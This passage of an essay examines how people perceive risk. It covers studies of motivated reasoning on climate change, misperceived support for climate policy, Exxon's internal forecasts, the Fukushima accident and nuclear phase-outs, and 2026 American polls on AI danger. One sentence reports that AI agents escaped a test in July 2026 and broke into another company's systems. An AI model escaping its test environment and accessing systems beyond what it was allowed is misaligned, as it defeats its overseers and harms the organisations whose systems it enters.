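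The researchers also measured outlook on two scales. One measured how far people accept a society ranked by wealth, race and sex, and the other how far they think government should limit individual choices for the common good. People who scored in the top half of the sample for both accepting hierarchy and favouring individual freedom rated climate change 3.15 on average. Those in the bottom half on both, whom Kahan and colleagues call egalitarian communitarians, rated it 7.4. Both groups were mostly political moderates, and the average member of each was an independent who leaned slightly towards one party.

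Overall, people with better scores in science and mathematics were slightly less worried about climate change. Better scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians and slightly less among hierarchical individualists. The two groups therefore disagreed most at the highest scores, where they should have disagreed least if ignorance caused the division. Kahan and colleagues suggest that knowledge and skill help people find evidence for their group's position and explain away evidence against it.

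The effect behind this famous finding is small. The correlation between scores and concern was 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship. If ratings within each group typically vary by about 3 points, the groups would differ by roughly 3.7 points among people with fairly low scores and 4.9 among people with fairly high ones. Most of the division was therefore present even among people who knew little science. A single survey also can't show that knowledge causes the division, since people who care most about politics may both learn more science and hold firmer views. Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and say that experiments should test it.

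### Whether skill makes bias worse

Kahan and three colleagues ran such an experiment and described it in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave people a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some, the study was about a skin treatment, and for others it was about gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with these numbers:

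| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Someone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. The shares in the last column, which participants had to calculate, support the opposite conclusion. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin treatment question. On the gun control question, they did better only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed most about what the table showed.

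Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to do so, but a reply on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether theirs was a convincing replication. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, registered their plan before trying again. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists their result among the failures to find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count it as mixed.

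Kahan and a co-author had argued that replications might fail because they used small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore checked with one of the original researchers that their sample would be representative enough, and recruited 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original experiment. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But being good with numbers helped them equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the bias appeared only among the less numerate half, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

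None of the five topics was climate change, where the evidence is less clear. The one independent success that Stagnaro and colleagues cite was an Australian study of climate change. But *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, which also used invented studies, found that numerate people were better at telling what the results showed. It also found bias in favour of people's existing attitudes, but could not establish whether numeracy strengthened or weakened this bias.

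The failed replications weaken the claim that clever people use their skill to protect their group's beliefs. There is better evidence for a moderate bias that people show whether or not they are good with numbers. The replications do not overturn the 2012 survey, in which outlook predicted concern about climate change far better than knowledge did.

### How disagreement can grow without bias

People's beliefs can also grow further apart as they learn more, even if they reason well. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60 percent chance that climate change is a serious danger, and Ben thinks there is a 40 percent chance. They trust different newspapers, so Ann reads reports that the danger is serious and Ben reads reports that it is not. Each believes the reports they read are twice as likely to appear if the reports' conclusion is true as if it is false.

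| Reports each has read | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| One | 75% | 25% |
| Three | 92% | 8% |

Neither of them has distorted the evidence to please friends. But in a survey, the well-read would still look more divided than the uninformed, as they did in Kahan's. At least one of the two is relying on poor sources, and a full explanation would have to include why. Ben may trust his newspaper because it flatters his group, or because it has been right about things he could check, such as local crime.

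Stagnaro and colleagues raise a similar problem with the gun-control experiment. A numerate person may trust their prior beliefs more, and so look harder for a mistake when a result contradicts them, as a scientist would with a surprising measurement. They therefore asked participants beforehand what they believed. After adjusting for these beliefs, they found that participants were still 8 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Distrust of the source should not have mattered much either, since participants were asked what the table showed, not whether it was true. Prior beliefs therefore seem to account for only a small part of the bias in this experiment, but they could account for much more outside the laboratory, where people choose what to read.

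### Support that people underestimate

If people take their views partly from those around them, it matters whether they know what others think. The economist Peter Andre and his colleagues added four questions about global warming to the Gallup World Poll of 2021–2022, which reached nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would, but the average guess was 43 percent. The average guess was too low in every country.

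Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found it in the United States too. They asked 6,119 adults to guess how many Americans worried about climate change or supported particular policies, then compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same policy descriptions.

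| View | Actual share of Americans | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support the Green New Deal, a plan for clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but Americans believed nearly the reverse. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than Democrats', but even Democrats guessed that fewer than half of Americans supported each policy. People who lived in conservative states or followed conservative news guessed lower than others with the same politics.

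Some of the error may have nothing to do with politics. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to avoid extreme guesses, so they guess too low for common views and too high for rare ones. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports five experiments with 5,081 people in which participants underestimated general support for climate action but overestimated how many people donated money or took political action. General habits of estimation could explain both errors. But guessing closer to half can't fully explain the American figures, because the average guesses were well below half.

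The polls may also overstate support. Saying yes to an interviewer has no consequences for the person answering, just as a mistaken belief about the climate has none for the voter. Americans who told Andre's team that they would give 1 percent of their income did later give 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not, so the answers tell us something about behaviour. But someone who guesses that 43 percent of others would really pay may be closer to the truth than the poll is. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* examined whether people hide their doubts, using a method in which they say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. If the average count rises by 0.3 when researchers add a sceptical statement to the list, about 30 percent of people agree with it. The results from Germany and the United States suggest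 that ordinary surveys may miss some sceptics.

### Whether correcting the error changes behaviour

In Andre's data, people who guessed that a higher share of others would contribute were more likely to say they would contribute themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each point in the guess. If higher guesses make people more willing, correcting a 26-point underestimate could raise the share willing to contribute by about 12 points. But willingness may instead affect the guesses, because generous people may assume that others are like them.

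Experiments that correct people's misperceptions of others' climate views have mostly produced disappointing results. In the most encouraging one, participants in the United States underestimated how many people think citizens should try to fight climate change. Those who were told the true figure, 79 percent, before dividing a sum of money gave $16 more on average, according to The Nation (2025). However, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that corrections had some effect on what people said they would donate but none on what they actually donated. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes what appears to be the published version of the same research.

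Other studies also found that people's knowledge is easier to change than their behaviour. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes a study in which people still remembered the true level of support two weeks later, but it had not changed their own beliefs, the policies they preferred or their plans. At first they thought climate policies slightly more feasible, but that effect faded. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) tested the correction in 11 countries and found it largely ineffective. People became slightly more willing to voice their views, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

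Correcting people's beliefs about others' support may also affect discussion and donations differently. In the experiment in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, people who learned the true level of support for a carbon tax were willing to attend a discussion of climate policy for a smaller payment. They did not donate more, and those who had overestimated support gave less than they otherwise would have. This makes sense if some people treat a donation as their share of a common effort and give less when they learn that fewer people support the tax than they had thought.

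Discussion matters if silence is part of the problem, as it seemed to be in Bygdaby, the Norwegian town where neighbours avoided talking about climate change. Telling the refinery worker in Oklahoma City a national percentage may still do little. Even if he is wrong about the country, he may be right about his colleagues, who can make his working day unpleasant. Correcting politicians' misperceptions might achieve more, since they can act on what they learn. Sparkman and colleagues cite a survey in which many congressional staff underestimated support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution.

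### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Some of what people believe about climate change comes from companies that profit from fossil fuels. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined what one of the largest knew about global warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared each with the warming that followed.

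Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections matched later temperatures within the margin of error, depending on how Supran and colleagues counted. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C that academic and government scientists predicted over a similar period. The company's projections were uncertain by about 21 percent, far too little to allow for no human-caused warming, but its public statements were very different from what its scientists projected.

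| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Projections about as accurate as those of outside scientists | 1999: "completely unproven" (Lee Raymond, chief executive) |
| When people could detect human-caused warming | About 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainty still limited any measure of the human role |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | 1982: about 1.3°C more warming | 2015: the models were too poor to tell (Rex Tillerson, chief executive) |
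| A coming ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would outweigh natural cooling | 2001: people in the 1970s "were concerned about global cooling" |

The contrast alone does not prove that every speaker was lying, since chief executives may not read their scientists' old papers. But Exxon staff had circulated the 1982 projection widely among managers, and a 1988 internal memo set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

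The company did not keep all of its research secret, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published scientific papers. Four of the 16 projections came from outside scientists. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard University funded Supran and colleagues. Supran and Oreskes have a stake in the argument, because they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in them. Their paper discloses these roles, and anyone can check the documents in public archives. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it misled people.

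### Faulty reasoning or interested parties

An oil company that publicly cast doubt on climate science was not necessarily reasoning badly. Its scientists had given it good forecasts, and delaying regulation would protect its sales. This is a problem of incentives, like the collective action problem between countries. Voters who accepted the company's doubts were mistaken because, like Ben, they trusted a source that did not deserve it.

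Nobody has measured how much of the American division the campaigns caused. Supran and colleagues compare what the company knew with what it said, but do not test whether anyone believed it. Kahan's theory is compatible with the campaigns having had an influence, because it explains why people adopt their group's view of a danger but not how the group came to hold that view. Someone had to connect global warming with attitudes to business and government. Oil companies had a motive, but politicians of both parties and environmental campaigners may also have contributed. A treaty that looked expensive would have divided people over regulation even if companies had spent nothing on persuasion.

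Stagnaro and colleagues found a bias of 9 percentage points in how people read a table. That seems too small to produce a division as wide as the one in Kahan's survey unless what people read and hear also contributes. But sponsored doubt does not always succeed. American shoppers bought fewer spray cans in the 1970s even though DuPont disputed the theory of ozone loss.

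## Nuclear power in Japan and Germany, neglected danger and excessive fear

Like Exxon, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received a good warning from its own staff, who calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. TEPCO had built no new defences by 11 March 2011, when a tsunami of roughly that size cut off the plant's power and three reactors melted down. Japan then shut all its reactors, and Germany decided to close its own permanently. Economists estimate that both reactions caused deaths, so nuclear power provides evidence of both neglect and excessive fear.

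### The forecast of 2008

When TEPCO applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of 3.122 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) notes that nobody can forecast a tsunami's height to the nearest millimetre even today. The company also lowered the bluff at the site from about 30 metres to 10, partly to make it easier to deliver equipment and pump up seawater.

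By 2002 TEPCO was planning for tsunamis of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, according to its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012). The company used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and assumed that no tsunami would start in the ocean trench off Fukushima, because none was on record there. A few months later the government's earthquake research body said it could not rule one out.

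In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that such a tsunami would cause a flood 15.7 metres high. (Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.4 to 10.2 metres, which seems to be the height at the seawater intakes, before the wave ran up the land.) Staff showed the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, in June, according to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. TEPCO then asked the engineers' society to study the question. The study was unfinished on 7 March 2011, when the company explained its calculations to the regulator.

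| Estimate or event | Height above local sea level |
|---|---|
| TEPCO's assumption in 1966 | 3.1 m |
| TEPCO's assumption from 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m |
| Ground at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 m |
| 2008 calculation, tsunami from the nearby trench | up to 15.7 m |
| Tsunami of March 2011 | 13–14 m |

Geologists had other evidence from the Jōgan tsunami, which struck the coast north of the plant in 869. A 1974 catalogue listed it among Japan's strongest. In 2008 TEPCO modelled the tsunami from a seismologist's draft paper and estimated a wave about 9 metres high. The company then searched for sand the tsunami might have left. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) reports none in the south of the prefecture, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite another account in which searchers found deposits north of the plant.

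A TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the 15.7-metre figure came from a trial calculation that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models" (*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*). Japanese criminal courts broadly accepted this. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, after lower courts found the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut down the plant.

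But a forecast too weak to support a criminal conviction can still justify a precaution. The earthquake research body had estimated the chance of a large tsunami earthquake at about 6 percent in 30 years for any one stretch of the trench, or 0.2 percent a year. The government now expects the accident to cost 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. Assuming such an earthquake would have caused an accident of that size, the expected loss was about $320 million a year. At a tenth of that probability, it would still have been $32 million a year. The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators, many of which were in basements. A few more generators on high ground would probably have been worth the money.

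### The safety myth

An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament interviewed 1,167 people about the Fukushima nuclear accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) describes how power companies and regulators had for years assured the public that nuclear safety was "guaranteed". *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* (Kingston, 2012) calls this faith in absolute safety a "myth" that kept TEPCO and the government from seeing the danger.

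A company that has promised absolute safety can't easily make its plants safer, because each improvement suggests that the promise was false. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO admits its people feared that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local communities might demand excessive measures and the reactors might have to close for a long time. DW quotes TEPCO as admitting a "latent fear" that it would have to shut plants until new measures were ready. Opponents were also suing to cancel another plant's permit, and the industry worried that stricter rules would help their case.

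The promise of safety also hindered planning for an accident. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, officials who began updating the emergency guidelines in 2006 worried about alarming residents who had often heard that the plants were safe. In a survey of evacuees, fewer than 15 percent had received training for a nuclear evacuation, and fewer than 10 percent recalled being told that an accident was possible. When the first evacuation order came, only a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew about the accident.

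It is hard to tell how far TEPCO's managers believed the myth. Their list of risks to the nuclear business included lost public trust and lower output but never a severe accident, which suggests they sincerely overlooked the danger. But they knew about the 2008 calculation, and they postponed their own deadline for an earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016 after learning that many reinforcements were needed.

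Caplan's rational irrationality can explain TEPCO's neglect of the tsunami danger because the managers who made the decisions had different incentives from the company. A false belief about tsunamis could ruin the company, and the government had to take control of it in 2012. For the managers, admitting the danger would have caused them trouble immediately, while an accident would probably have happened under their successors, much as disasters do when elected leaders neglect prevention.

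### A regulator that relied on the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission found that it lacked expertise of its own. The agency told power companies that they did not have to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked them to write the justification for this omission. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents.

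The companies also negotiated through a lobbying association, which fought to keep measures against severe accidents voluntary. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if an explosion destroyed much of the site. The Japanese agency did not pass these measures on. In 2011 TEPCO's workers had to improvise with fire engines and spare batteries, and the company later acknowledged that these improvised measures were very similar to what the American order required.

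A regulator can be strict and still miss the main danger. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026), a private review, compares Japanese regulation to homework, in which the regulator set tasks, the company completed them, and everyone then treated the plant as safe. The alternative is to give the company a goal, such as protecting residents from harm in an accident, and let it decide how to meet that goal. This makes it harder to ignore a danger that no task covers, but the regulator then needs enough expertise to judge whether the company's plan would work.

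### Whether Japanese culture was to blame

In his preface to the English summary, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed habits such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and "groupism", and thought other Japanese people might well have acted the same way in those jobs. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reported that the inquiry held "Japanese culture itself" responsible.

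The political scientist Gerald Curtis replied in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. Critics also noticed that the Japanese version, which is the official one, lacks the "Made in Japan" passage. Unlike that passage, the commission's formal conclusions trace the accident to organisations and regulations, which a government can change by law.

The best evidence against the cultural explanation is the Onagawa plant, which another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, runs under the same national regulator. It was the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake, and a wave of about 13 metres hit it too. In 1968 local people's accounts had suggested a likely maximum of only 3 metres. The company's engineers did not know how high the tsunamis of 869 and 1611 had risen at the site, but they took them into account and built at 14.8 metres. The plant shut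 down safely. At Tokai, further south, workers had finished a higher wall around the seawater pumps two days before the tsunami.

Experience may explain part of the difference, since destructive tsunamis had struck the coast that begins near Onagawa in 1896 and 1933. Other countries have made similar mistakes. In 1999, a storm broke through the flood walls at the French plant of Le Blayais. The designers of the walls had allowed for the highest tide but not for the force of the waves. Still, some evidence suggests a lasting national problem in Japan. The International House of Japan review found the same weaknesses in crisis management during the Covid-19 pandemic, under a different ruling party.

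### What the reaction cost Japan

The government ordered 146,520 people to leave their homes. The number of evacuees, including those who left by choice, peaked at about 160,000, according to International House of Japan's *Introduction* (2026), and many later faced bullying and discrimination. In March 2011 alone, 60 patients died from complications of being evacuated from hospitals and nursing homes.

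After the accident, Japanese power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because they could not afford to heat their homes. Prices rose most where utilities had relied most on nuclear power, and the researchers used these differences to measure how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose. They then examined whether very cold weather killed more people as prices rose. Their data covered 21 cities with 28 percent of the population.

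| Cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Radiation | 130 projected over the long term |
| Evacuation | 1,232 |
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities, 2011–2014 | 1,280 |
| Higher electricity prices, if all Japan was like those cities | about 4,600 |

All these figures are uncertain. The study behind the radiation projection gives a range of 15 to 1,100 deaths. In 2018 the government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal cancer. Fukushima Prefecture counts about 2,300 deaths related to the disaster, but these include people who died from the hardships of the earthquake and tsunami. The estimate for prices may also reflect other changes, since the government was urging everyone to save electricity. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), the published version of the price study, no longer includes in its abstract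 the claim that prices killed more people than the accident did.

Comparing these deaths also doesn't settle whether Japan should have closed its reactors, because closing them could only prevent another accident, not undo the one that had happened. An extrapolation to the whole country puts deaths from the price rise at about 1,140 a year. If another accident would kill 1,362 people, as many as radiation and evacuation together in the table, closing the reactors would save lives overall only if it prevented at least one accident every 14 months. If the $160 billion is counted as well, at $14.2 million per statistical life, closing them would have to prevent at least one every 11 years, and Japan had suffered one in more than 40 years.

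A short closure was still reasonable, because the commission had found measures against severe accidents practically ineffective across the country. Keeping nearly all the reactors shut for years is much harder to defend. The government could also have prevented many of the winter deaths by subsidising electricity for people who struggled to pay for it.

### What the phase-out cost Germany

In 2002 Germany's centre-left government passed a law to phase out nuclear power by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and set a timetable for closing the rest.

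Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records from power plants and used it to estimate how the plants would have run without the phase-out. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The 2022 journal version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

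These estimates assume that wind and solar power would have grown as much without the phase-out. If the phase-out helped persuade Germans to pay for renewable energy, its cost was lower than estimated. The usual reply is that with the reactors still running, the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal instead. The European Union also caps total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany should partly displace emissions elsewhere, though the cap does not protect people near German coal plants from soot. Some of the cost also results from the law of 2002, which Germany passed long before Fukushima.

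The conclusion holds even if the estimates are wrong by a wide margin. If an accident in Germany cost as much as Fukushima, about €150 billion, the closures would have had to prevent one every 20 to 50 years to be worth their cost. Germany closed ten reactors during the study period. By 2011 there had been three major accidents worldwide in about 14,500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one roughly every 500 years.

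### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues began studying why people fear some technologies much more than others. In one study they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. The scales covered qualities such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Later studies used up to 81 hazards and 18 scales.

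Hazards that seemed uncontrollable also tended to seem involuntary, catastrophic and unfair, a combination Slovic called dread. Hazards that people could not observe also tended to be new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored very high on both sets of traits. League members ranked it the most dangerous of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings matched yearly deaths more closely (a correlation of 0.92) than the League's did (0.62). The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

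Expected deaths predict this demand less well partly because people are thinking of a very bad year rather than an average one. Baruch Fischhoff, who worked with Slovic, recalls in Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* that strong opponents of nuclear power thought it killed very few people a year. Experts agreed, but the two groups differed over how bad a very bad year could be. Slovic added that people treat an accident in a poorly understood technology as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody, but it did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

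The ratings are famous but have limited predictive power. They describe averages for each hazard, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that they explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. The same questionnaire also measured both dread and the wish for regulation, so someone who already wants nuclear power banned may rate it as dreadful for that reason.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

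Lay people care about who bears a risk, whether they agreed to it and whether they can trust those in charge, so Slovic did not conclude that they were simply wrong. Fukushima Daiichi made electricity for the Tokyo region, while the people who lost their homes lived in Fukushima. They had accepted the plant because of a promise that TEPCO and the regulator had no right to make. Death counts leave out these concerns, as well as the loss of a town that nobody can live in for years.

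This is a good reason to give nuclear risk more weight than expected deaths alone would justify, but a weaker reason to replace reactors with coal. People downwind of a coal plant have not consented to its smoke either, and the smoke kills some of them even when nothing goes wrong. They get less sympathy because nobody can tell which deaths the smoke caused.

### Both countries by 2026

Fear of nuclear power has declined since electricity became expensive. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, an *Asahi* newspaper poll in early 2023 found that 51 percent of Japanese people supported restarting reactors, the first majority since the accident. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April, 59 percent of Germans said that closing their country's last reactors was wrong.

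In 2012 Japan replaced its regulator with one outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and it now plans to get about a fifth of the country's electricity from reactors in 2040. Fifteen reactors had restarted by January 2026, including one at Onagawa and the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the accident. That month Chubu Electric admitted that its staff might have selected earthquake data to help its Hamaoka plant pass a safety review. The new regulator halted the review.

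Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the gas shortage. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake. His government has not reversed it, and the owners are already dismantling the plants.

### Why AI got different treatment

AI seems to score high on both of Slovic's groups of qualities. It is new, even its developers don't fully understand how it works, and some of them warn that it could kill everyone. Yet an American company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor but not to train an AI model.

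Nuclear power came out of a secret weapons programme, and the US government controlled it completely until a 1954 law let private companies build reactors under licence. Public fear did not start this regulation, but it made it stricter. Synolakis and Kânoğlu recount that American opponents in the 1970s stopped only one plant, but made permits so slow and costly that companies planned no new plants for almost three decades. AI was developed in private companies that sold ordinary software, so there was no licensing system for public fear to make stricter.

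Reactors also have neighbours, who can sue or vote against them, and Japanese companies normally seek the local governor's agreement before a restart. A dangerous AI model threatens no particular community that could oppose it in this way. The benefits of AI are also easier to see. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, whereas millions of people choose to use AI at work or at home, which makes it feel voluntary and familiar. Finally, the public first learned of nuclear energy through the bombing of Hiroshima, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

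If the lack of a disaster is the main reason, a serious AI accident could bring strict rules quickly, and Germany's experience suggests that some of those rules would do more harm than good. Rules written before an accident would have a different weakness, because a new regulator would have to learn much of what it knew from the leading AI developers, as Japan's nuclear regulator did from TEPCO. Few people outside those companies can test their most capable models thoroughly.

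## What the public believes about AI danger and what it does about it

Fear of nuclear power led governments to tighten rules they had already made. By 2026 many people feared AI too, but few made it a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

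| Share of all voters | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue |
|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% |
| Do not think it likely | 4% | 69% |

About 7 percent of people who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding could explain the difference. In this poll, expecting AI to end humanity had almost no connection with salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others.

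The headline goes too far in saying these voters don't care. Each could name only two issues, and someone worried about rent and medical bills would have used both. Others may leave AI out because they think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*, then said he had no way to control where AI was going. Still, rent would not matter if humanity went extinct, so a voter who sincerely thought extinction likely, and thought governments could prevent it, would have a strong reason to put it first.

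### What changed after the July attack

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. In September, a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and the heads of several AI developers called for slower development. Pollsters asked many new questions about AI that month, but only questions they had asked before can show whether opinion changed.

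| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 44% yes (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% yes |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? | 36% yes (August 2026) | 39% yes |
| Do you oppose an AI data centre in your community? | 65% yes (March 2026) | 72% yes |

The first question comes from Quinnipiac University. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that pessimism about AI rose 11 points between the first two polls, which is too much to be chance. The second release of that name (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a fall of two points by September, which is well within the margin of error. Americans therefore became more pessimistic about AI before its agents attacked anyone, and the attack did not make them expect more harm in their own lives.

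Reuters/Ipsos asked the second question. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the September figure was the highest since it began asking in March. But the margin of error was 3 points, so the rise since August could be chance. The August poll also came after the attack, so the comparison captures only the effect of September's warnings.

Availability bias, which may explain why flood insurance sales jump after a flood, should have changed people's views of AI more than it did. Davies and Roy-Stang, in their review of biases that might affect judgements of AI, note that people who see the same claim in many headlines may come to believe it whatever the evidence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, yet the coverage seems to have had little effect on how much harm people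 expected from AI.

### How wording moves the answers

Other polls could give the impression that fear of AI rose sharply over the summer. In mid-September Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results, which are shown below with those of two other polls.

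| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? (The Argument, June) | 27% yes |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? (Politico, September) | 37% "significant" or almost certain; 63% at least "moderate" |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac, September) | 38% very concerned; 73% at least somewhat |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could honestly tell the first pollster that it is unlikely, the second that the risk is moderate and the third that she is very concerned. The difference between 27 and 73 percent may therefore come mostly from how the questions were worded, rather than from a change in opinion over the summer. In March, 80 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, but that question was about AI in general, which includes jobs, schools and fake videos,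 so comparing it with the later polls doesn't show that fear of extinction fell.

Support for slowing AI down depends just as much on how the question is asked. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. When Politico's poll made Americans choose between a pause to reduce the risks and further development for more benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A middle option attracts people who would otherwise have to pick a side, so a poll without one can't show how many want a complete halt.

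People who say they fear AI may also be thinking mainly of what humans will do with it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

Politico's pollsters asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, called this a typical technology panic, in which people see few harms today but fear the future. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI, and predicted that people would become less afraid as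 they gained experience with it.

American trends do not support that prediction so far. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44 to 55 percent. The new users and the new pessimists may be different people, so the polls do not prove that using AI makes anyone more afraid of it. Chilson's first point is stronger, because frightened people can be wrong and none of these polls is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

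### AI at the midterm elections

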